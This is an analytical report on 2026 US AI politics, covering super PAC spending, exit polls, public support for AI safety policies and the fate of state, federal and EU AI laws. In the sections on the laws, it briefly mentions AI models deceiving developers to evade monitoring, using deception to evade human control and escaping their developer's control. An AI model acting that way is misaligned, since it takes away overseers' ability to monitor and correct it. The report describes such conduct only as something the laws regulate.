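*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by industry super PACs at $27.9 million and spending by super PACs calling for stricter rules at $44.4 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies (including Anthropic), executives and investors by late September.

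Most of the spending came before the general election. The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who wrote a New York bill to regulate AI and lost his primary for Congress. By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

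Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage lists for it. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. All six candidates targeted by Tomorrow Together lost, as did all five targeted by Guardrails Alliance. Both groups targeted Husted, so their 11 successes involved ten candidates.

Party explains nearly all of these results. Gage names 13 candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First backed, but does not name the industry network's winners in safe seats. All five Democrats among the 13 won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In one Florida district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by the industry network, beat the Republican backed by Public First. Nine of the ten candidates whom the two smaller groups attacked were Republicans. As Gage warns, the effect of the money is hard to separate from a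 Democratic wave that flipped more than 40 House seats. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters rewarded candidates for their position on AI safety.

### Did AI move votes?

The strongest evidence that worry about AI affected votes comes from the exit polls. In NBC's, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, including 23% who called them crucial. In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter considered AI data centres crucial.

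But large majorities in NBC's poll also called other issues crucial or major: 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. Including the 56% for AI and data centres, the average voter gave that rating to almost four of the five issues. NBC also combined AI and data centres in one item, so a voter worried about extinction and a voter worried about electricity bills would both have rated it important.

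An experiment in TrueDot.ai's survey shows how much such figures depend on wording. TrueDot.ai split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. The gap was 24 points, and with almost 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce one of more than 4 or 5. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but that doesn't explain a difference between two halves of the same sample. If the same reduction applied to NBC's 56%, that figure would fall to about 32%.

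Even that would overestimate how many votes changed. A lifelong Democrat who disliked data centres could truthfully say the issue influenced her, even if she would have voted the same way without it.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were opposed, so opponents would have leaned Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote.

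Democrats seem to have been more trusted on data centres than on AI as a whole. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a Hart Research exit poll gave them a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, a campaign group, released the poll, which is a reason for caution about the exact figure. The comparison with AP-NORC's two-point difference on AI as a whole is also loose, because AP-NORC surveyed all adults and did so a month earlier.

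Reason makes the best case that data centres mattered as an issue. It argues that 3% naming them as the country's top issue is a lot for something nobody would have named in 2024, and that anger about them fed the wider anger about prices. The magazine supports building data centres, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the backlash. But it also reports that Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them. Alternatively, candidates in harder races may have been more willing to try the message.

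Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of it voters could see and vote against. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event Mills covered that the voters he heard felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control. They were not angry about one particular thing AI had done. In TrueDot.ai's survey, 28% of people said that politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who said data centres had.

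Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. That fits the evidence better than either side's claims before the election, when safety groups insisted that AI would shift votes and industry groups dismissed the idea. Data centres may still have tipped a close race somewhere. Researchers could test that better by comparing the swing to Democrats in similar counties with and without a disputed data centre than by asking voters to explain their choices.

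## Which safety policies does the public support, and how firmly?

Most Americans support safety rules for AI when pollsters ask about them, even though few name AI as a voting priority. Requiring companies to meet safety standards is about as popular as any AI policy that pollsters have tested. Support for stopping development is much less firm. In one survey, it fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory safeguards.

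### Policies for each fear

The table sorts policies by the danger their wording names or plainly implies. Pollsters differ in how readily they let people say they are unsure, so the last column counts only people with an opinion:

support among people with an opinion = support / (support + opposition)

| Danger | Policy | Poll (2026) | Support | Opposition | Support among people with an opinion |
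|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control | Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | AIPI, June | 86% | 6% | 93% |
| Losing control | No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | AIPI, June | 82% | 8% | 91% |
| Losing control | Pause in AI development | Politico, September | 48% | 31% | 61% |
| Losing control and misuse | Mandatory safeguards rather than no regulation | AIPI, June | 78% | 8% | 91% |
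| Misuse | Required safety tests, including against weaponisation | AIPI, June | 71% | 13% | 85% |
| Misuse | Limits on sharing AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | AIPI, June | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| Misuse | Government tests for help with cyberattacks and weapons | AIPI, June | 59% | 23% | 72% |
| None named | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | Quinnipiac, September | 86% | 9% | 91% |

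The AIPI figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording of its June survey of 1,007 likely voters. AIPI favours regulation and surveys volunteers, so its results need checking against other polls. Its result on safety standards matches Quinnipiac University's when undecided respondents are excluded. Quinnipiac found eight points more support overall, but fewer of its respondents were undecided.

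AP-NORC's September poll, which used a random sample, also gives some independent support to AIPI's results on human control. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune. About as many said the same about protecting workers.

But AIPI's statements about control were unusually easy to agree with. It asked people whether "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", and gave no argument against one. Its questions about testing and export limits included objections, such as the risk of slowing American companies down. The higher figures for control therefore don't show that people support regulation more when they fear losing control than when they fear misuse. When AIPI asked about shared international safety standards, it mentioned loss of human control among the reasons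 in favour and competition from China among the reasons against. Only 55% supported the standards, and 26% opposed them.

The off-switch question also does not specify how the switch would work. AIPI lists possibilities including placing controls on the specialised computers that run AI, withdrawing access to a model, and cutting the power to a data centre. People who support an off switch may disagree about which of these to require or who should be allowed to use it.

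AIPI's survey has more than twenty questions on policy, but none on deepfake bans, labels for AI-made content, age limits or companion chatbots. This selection reflects AIPI's focus on losing control of AI and may not match the public's priorities.

Questions about attitudes give some hints about support for those policies. Labels on AI-made content would probably be popular, since most people told Pew that being able to recognise it was highly important. A ban on deepfakes would probably have more support than a ban on companion chatbots, because far more people in YouGov's August 2023 survey condemned AI impersonation than condemned AI conversation for lonely people. Limits for children might be more popular than limits for adults, since most people in Annenberg's summer survey expected AI to be bad for children's safety online. But none of these questions mentioned a law, and people can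 disapprove of something without wanting to ban it.

### Who would enforce the rules?

AIPI calls party differences on its main safety questions "negligible". On the off switch, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed. The gap is much wider in Annenberg's summer survey, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record, and Republicans have an obvious reason to judge a Republican administration less harshly.

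Two of AIPI's own questions show a similar effect. In each party, 72% supported a bill that would make companies test their most powerful systems before release. When AIPI described tests the federal government was already doing with AI companies, support fell to 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. The questions differ in other ways, but the larger drop among Democrats makes sense if some of them distrusted the people running the tests.

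Few people want to leave safety to the companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In June, AIPI found that voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and mandatory government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Donald Trump announced an agreement on 29 September under which the industry would police itself. The agreement includes safety assessments by outsiders, but companies take part voluntarily. Quinnipiac finished its interviews two days before the announcement, so the 86% who supported requiring companies to meet independent standards were not reacting to the deal.

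### Pause, ban or slow down?

Support for stopping AI development depends mostly on the other options:

| Poll (2026) | Alternatives to stopping | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico, September | Continuing development | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |
| AIPI, June | Mandatory safeguards | 21% |

The policy AIPI called a "ban" was a pause that would have made it illegal to build more powerful systems until research had shown they would be safe. AIPI described it the same way in both questions, so the 42-point difference comes from the alternative offered. At least 42% of voters must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over safeguards. These voters seem to want protection more than they want AI to stop.

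The two September polls fit this explanation. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, and 47% chose it. Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continuing to build powerful AI for its benefits, at least as Landymore reports the question. Some of the 48% who chose a pause would presumably have accepted a slowdown. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to want a pause (58% to 44%) and less likely to want to continue (28% to 40%).

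CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow, as Labow reports. AP-NORC asked about the pace of development rather than about policy, so some of the 64% may not want the government to act. Together, the polls are good evidence that most Americans would like AI to advance more slowly, but only about a fifth to a third choose to stop it when given a middle option.

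### When safety has a price

Support for a policy is firmer if it lasts after people hear the possible downsides. Quinnipiac tried to test this by asking about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so many of them would see a slowdown as a benefit. The 86% result is therefore weaker evidence of firm support than the wording suggests.

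Falling behind China is a more serious drawback, because most Americans care about staying ahead. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% said staying ahead of China in AI mattered, Claims Journal reports. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a similar result from a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people. In a Gallup poll, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and more people thought the country was falling behind (22%) than moving ahead (12%).

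Many people want both AI safety and a lead over China. Quinnipiac found that 81% of adults put safety before innovation. Since 69% wanted to stay ahead of China, at least half (81 + 69 − 100) held both views. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured keeping rules on AI safety and data security, but it didn't ask which rules.

In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The survey made voters choose between the two goals, which pollsters must do to find out which one matters more. Swartz gives no percentage, so the majority could be narrow.

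In March 2025, Change Research also found a majority across party lines for stricter rules, even if they made American companies less competitive globally. For 2026, Swartz reports only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Republican support may have weakened, or losing the lead to China may have sounded worse than being less competitive.

When Politico's September poll asked people to choose between safety and leadership, 43% would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety, 37% preferred to lead, and 20% chose neither. Support for safety led by six points, compared with 77 points in Quinnipiac's question about standards.

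Other questions have produced much larger margins. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that would manage AI's risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China. "Careful" is an attractive word, and voters could choose that answer without saying they would accept falling behind other countries. In a poll it shared with TIME in 2024, AIPI also found that large majorities in both parties were unconvinced by the case for racing China.

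Rivalry with China can also be a reason to regulate. In AIPI's June survey, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized giving developers freedom to innovate. And 70% supported requiring AI companies to protect their systems against foreign governments. Politicians who oppose safety rules because of China can therefore expect some voters to support those rules for the same reason.

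The downsides mentioned in these questions fall mainly on companies or the country as a whole. A tougher test would be to ask about something respondents might lose themselves. Medical research is a good candidate because it is the only one of seven areas where Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found more optimists than pessimists, with 57% expecting a positive effect. People who want to slow AI down might hesitate if told that new treatments would take longer to arrive.

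### Pre-emption and the undecided

Opinion is much less settled on pre-emption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. When YouGov asked in April 2026 about "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI", 31% of respondents were in favour, 40% were opposed and 30% were not sure. Only 36% felt strongly either way.

With that many people undecided, neither side has a majority. Supporters would need to win over about two-thirds of the undecided to reach one, and opponents just over a third. In the same survey, only 11% were unsure how much AI should be regulated; 75% wanted more regulation, 9% wanted no change and 4% wanted less. People evidently find it easier to say they want rules than to decide which level of government should write them.

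AIPI found only 16% support for pre-emption two months later, about half of YouGov's figure. It offered three positions instead of asking for support or opposition:

| Who should regulate AI? (AIPI, June 2026) | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| States should not be allowed to | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| States, until Congress passes a law | 50% | 54% | 47% |
| States should set their own rules | 20% | 19% | 20% |
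| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 13% |

AIPI adds the second and third positions and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. That is a fair summary of what people want while Congress has passed no law. But people who chose "until Congress passes a law" may be content for that law to replace the states' rules. Adding the first and second positions gives 66% who might accept pre-emption as part of a federal law. The result is strong evidence that the public opposes blocking state laws without replacing them, but weak evidence that it opposes a national standard that overrides them.

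Annenberg's spring survey also suggests that many people see state laws as a substitute for federal action. It found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. However, a federal lead could still leave room for stricter state laws. Pollsters could measure how many people would give up state laws in exchange for a federal one by describing a particular federal law and asking whether it should override state laws.

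### The same people, four months apart

People who answer a policy question without much thought may give a different answer next time. The Annenberg panel is a better test of this than most polls, because 1,241 of the 1,330 people interviewed in February and March 2026 took part again in June and July.

| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in full samples | Change among people interviewed twice |
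|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Government has done too much | 8% | 8% | +0.1 points | −0.6 points |
| Oppose new data centres nearby | 49% | 61% | +11.8 points | +12.5 points |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country | 42% | 39% | −2.4 points | −1.4 points |

Demand for more regulation held steady and may have grown a little. Among people interviewed twice, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.3 to +7.1 points, so a fall of more than a fraction of a point is unlikely. This interval is narrower than the one for the full samples because comparing the same people over time removes chance differences in who was sampled.

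In Annenberg's results, strong opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 31% to 44% in four months. Among Republicans, total opposition rose from 39% to 54%, so most of them had come to oppose something their party's president was promoting. These shifts on a concrete, local question show that the steadiness on regulation wasn't just a matter of people repeating their old answers.

Totals can stay the same even when people change their minds in opposite directions. Annenberg correlated people's two answers. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean the first answer didn't help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centres, so individual answers changed a fair amount, although some of that is ordinary survey noise. Annenberg doesn't report a correlation for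 the regulation question. Its published figures show that the public as a whole still wants more regulation, but not how many individuals have a settled view.

The AI Policy Institute's results have also stayed much the same in 2026, although it surveyed different groups. In its *New Polling* (2026), which covers January and February, 81% of likely voters in toss-up House districts, and the same share in states with competitive Senate races, preferred safeguards to no regulation. In June the national figure was 78%. In a May Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

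AIPI's figures for young voters deserve less trust. AIPI found that only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred mandatory review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Annenberg, which recruits at random, found that people under 30 were if anything more supportive of regulation than others, with 74% saying the government had done too little. The different age groups and questions could explain some of the gap, but young people who join online survey panels may also be unusually comfortable with AI.

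### Would support fall if worry eased?

People who are pessimistic about AI are more likely to want more regulation, but many optimists want it too. In Annenberg's spring survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little. So did 57% of those who expected equal good and harm, and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much support for regulation depends on worry. The most pessimistic group made up 22% of adults, and 83% of them said "too little", compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and harm. If the whole pessimistic group came to answer like the second group, the national share saying "too little" would fall by 0.22 × (83 − 57), or about six points, to near 60%. This assumes that people whose mood improves will think like those who were less worried all along, which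 may be wrong. Even so, it suggests that a majority would still support regulation after a much larger improvement in mood than Annenberg recorded in 2026.

AIPI's survey can't show how support for a policy changes when people swap one fear for another, because the danger, the policy and the objections all change from one question to the next. Testing that would take an experiment that randomly assigned people to read about loss of control, fraud or over-reliance, then asked them all the same policy questions.

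*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI down or banning some advanced systems, using answers from 1,099 Americans in a 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey. People who see more risk may also differ in politics, age or trust in government, so a link between perceived risk and support wouldn't show that alarming people makes them back a ban.

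*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a survey experiment on how people want AI regulated. Before the experiment, respondents place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". The scale can separate worried people from relaxed ones, but it doesn't show what they worry about, because someone who fears extinction and someone who fears a cloned voice on the phone could both choose seven.

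## Which safety policies have lasted as worry moved?

By December 2026, Americans in at least some states had legal protection against each of the three dangers. Most of the policies that had failed by then either would have cost companies a lot or came from a president acting without Congress. Laws against visible harms such as fake nudes have mostly lasted so far, and so has a California law about catastrophes that haven't happened.

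A durable policy survives a change of government, opposition from industry and a fall in public attention. Hardly any AI policy has faced all three. A law that only supportive governments have administered may not survive a hostile one. A law can also survive only in part, if legislators remove the provisions companies disliked most.

### Two theories of what happens after an alarm

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans' attention to a domestic problem usually goes through five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry. Then dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that somebody can solve it soon. Gradually they realise that solving it would be expensive, and that it partly results from arrangements that benefit many of them. They get discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to a newer problem. In the last stage, the old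 problem gets only occasional bursts of interest.

According to Downs, the public is most likely to lose interest in problems that hurt a minority, come from something that benefits a majority or a powerful few, and no longer excite people. Sexual deepfakes and chatbot-related suicides fit the first two conditions. Loss of control has hurt hardly anybody yet, though it is more dramatic than most policy subjects. The theory therefore predicts that attention to all three fears will fade, while electricity bills should hold attention for longer because nearly everyone pays them.

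Downs was writing about attention, though, which is closer to salience than to worry. Very few people have named technology in Gallup's monthly question about the country's main problem, so attention to AI may not have peaked yet. Downs also thought that new programmes and agencies "almost always persist", so his theory doesn't predict that governments will repeal what they did during the alarm.

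*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) examined 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. Activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it in the five areas where this comparison was possible. The difference was small in transport, where the decade after the peak had 19% of all transport activity and each of the three decades before it had 16% or 17%. Governments typically replaced or reorganised the bodies they had set up, which Peters and Hogwood call "succession". These counts can't show whether an agency kept doing the same job.

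The other theory is about demand for policy. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public with a thermostat, which stops calling for heat once the room is warm enough:

demand for more policy = policy the public wants − policy it has

Suppose the public wants regulation at level 7 on a ten-point scale and has level 3, so demand for more is 4. If a new law raises regulation to level 5, demand falls to 2, although the public still wants level 7. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and social spending from the late 1970s to 1991, when support for further increases fell after Congress raised spending.

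For AI, the theory predicts that fewer people will ask for more regulation once governments act. It predicts that people will want the new laws repealed only if governments go further than the public wanted. Wlezien also limits the theory to subjects where policy is clear and people are paying attention. AI policy in 2026 was a mixture of state laws, presidential orders and voluntary agreements that few voters could have described.

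Public demand for more regulation hasn't fallen so far. In Annenberg's panel it held steady between late winter and early summer 2026, while New York finished amending its safety law and the White House announced a scheme for testing new models. Perhaps few people noticed these changes, or perhaps they did but the amount of regulation they wanted rose just as quickly. Annenberg's question measures only the gap between the regulation people want and what they think exists, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

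### What became of the main policies

| Policy | Fear | Signed | Vote | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Losing control | October 2023 | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Losing control | Never | Senate 32–1 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Losing control | September 2025 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | In force since January 2026 |
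| New York RAISE Act | Losing control | December 2025 | Senate 58–1 | Starts January 2027 |
| Federal testing framework | Losing control | June 2026 | None | Voluntary on paper |
| Illinois SB 315 | Losing control | July 2026 | House unanimous | Starts January 2027 |
| California election deepfake laws | Misuse | September 2024 | Passed both houses | Struck down August 2025 |
| Take It Down Act | Misuse | May 2025 | House 409–2 | Fully in force since May 2026 |
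| California SB 243 | Dependence | October 2025 | Assembly 59–1, Senate 33–3 | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 1064 | Dependence | Never | Passed both houses | Vetoed October 2025 |

The policies that the table lists under loss of control also deal with misuse, because they cover the most advanced models and any disasters they might cause. New York's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the possible causes include a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon and one that evades its developer's control.

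### Laws on losing control

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. The order defined these to include models that could use deception to evade human control. Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Part of Biden's policy outlasted the order. His administration had set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it running. This is the kind of succession Peters and Hogwood describe.

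A year later, Trump issued his own order, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order rules out any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models, which didn't return until 1 July. Seventeen months after dropping Biden's reporting rules, the government arguably had more power over new models than those rules had given it. The next president could abandon the framework as easily as Trump abandoned Biden's order.

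California's first attempt at a law failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to give the state attorney general their safety plans and to be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute's *SB 1047 veto*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

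Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models, so his published objection doesn't explain why one bill failed and the other passed. A more likely reason is that SB 53 requires much less of companies. It makes them publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement and nothing like SB 1047's liability for harm. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls it a "pared-back successor" to a bill that industry had opposed, and Anthropic endorsed it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records comfortable majorities in both houses. The off switch that SB 53 dropped was the most popular policy in AIPI's 2026 poll, so public support was evidently not enough to get it into law.

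New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was weakened before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. The legislature's version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that pressure from the technology industry led to the milder text. As amended in March, the act has a maximum fine of $3 million.

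The amended law still covers loss of control. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and clearly makes a catastrophe more likely.

New York has since begun to make its rules stricter. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers could start registering on 10 November. A week later, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version that would require independent audits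 and might limit companies' computing power. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that Hochul has said the state could require a "kill switch". It may be easier to strengthen a weak law that already has an office to run it than it was to pass a strong bill.

Illinois already goes further than California. Its SB 315 covers models that escape their developer's control, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), and requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year. The audits don't begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues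 that the three states' laws now amount to a national framework.

The fate of these policies probably tracked public worry only by coincidence. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction was falling when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and close to its lowest when Trump revoked Biden's order, and it had mostly recovered by the time SB 53 passed. But Trump had promised before the election to repeal the order, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 while concern was falling.

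### Laws on misuse

The Take It Down Act is the main federal law against AI misuse. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove an image after a victim complains. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote and the House by 409 to 2. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and the removal rule took effect a year later.

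Large technology companies, including Meta and Google, supported the act, and the president who signed it is still in office, so it hasn't yet faced industry opposition or a change of government. Public attention didn't obviously fall either, since the Grok scandal came between the signing and the removal rule. The vote does suggest that a future Congress would have little interest in repealing the act.

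Almost every state had some law on deepfakes by 2025, and more than half had rules for deepfakes in elections. Courts have struck down some of the election laws. In September 2024, eight months after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, Newsom signed a law that restricted deceptive election deepfakes and another that made large platforms block or label them. A federal judge struck down both in August 2025, ruling that the first violated the right to free speech and the second conflicted with a federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post.

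Political deepfakes were about as visible as any AI harm in 2024, but that did not protect these laws. Courts are a fourth threat to whether a policy lasts, along with new governments, industry and fading public interest. They threaten rules about speech more than rules about safety reports or fake nudes.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue. The break reminders are the clearest sign that the law addresses dependence.

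On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if the software was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology trade groups had opposed the bill, and Newsom said it might amount to a complete ban for minors. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen other AI bills that he signed or vetoed that season.

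New York has required operators of companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts since November 2025, and more laws may follow. The state legislature passed further chatbot bills in 2026, but in mid-October Gonzalez was still urging Governor Hochul to sign them (*New York still needs more AI regulation*, 2026). No law on companion chatbots has yet been in force for as long as Biden's order was.

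Lawmakers have done much less about the worry about dependence that Americans most often raise in Pew surveys, which is that AI will make people lazier and less able to think. A reminder every three hours does nothing to help an adult who has stopped writing his own emails, and it is hard to imagine a popular law that would.

### The fight over pre-emption

Congress could end several state laws at once by pre-empting them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and laws protecting people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn then withdrew her support, partly because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

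The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision because it had clearly lost by then. Many Republican opponents, including 17 governors, also wanted to defend the powers of the states, whatever they thought of AI. Still, the vote removed the provision, and Congress had not passed a replacement by the following December, when Trump tried to act without one.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the year that followed. An order signed on 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting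 state laws such as Colorado's. None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither presidents nor agencies can cancel state laws.

They may still have had an effect. Colorado's 2024 AI Act addressed discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, rather than any of the three fears. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both went to court over it. Before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the original, signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, so the act was replaced without a change of government in the state.

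In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft in Congress that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main contents of the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would leave protections for minors in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

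Proposals to override state AI laws have repeatedly exempted child safety. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise did so, as did the part of Trump's December order that told officials what to recommend to Congress. The order also exempted state rules on data centre infrastructure, the part of AI that voters have been most willing to vote against. Advocates of pre-emption seem to think that overriding a child-protection law would hurt them more politically than overriding a law about incident reports, and they are probably right.

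On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Democrats take over the House in January, so this version of preemption has better prospects than before the midterms. It might also suit the many voters who told AIPI that states should regulate AI until Congress does. Its effect would depend largely on who decides whether a state law is more protective.

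### A European law that became weaker and stricter at once

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, an amendment to its AI Act, postponed some duties and added a new ban. The AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets credit. Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, which took effect on 27 July, moved them to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

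The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The European Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, did not include this ban. Lawmakers added it after the Grok scandal broke about six weeks later. The Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced the start of the ban this December.

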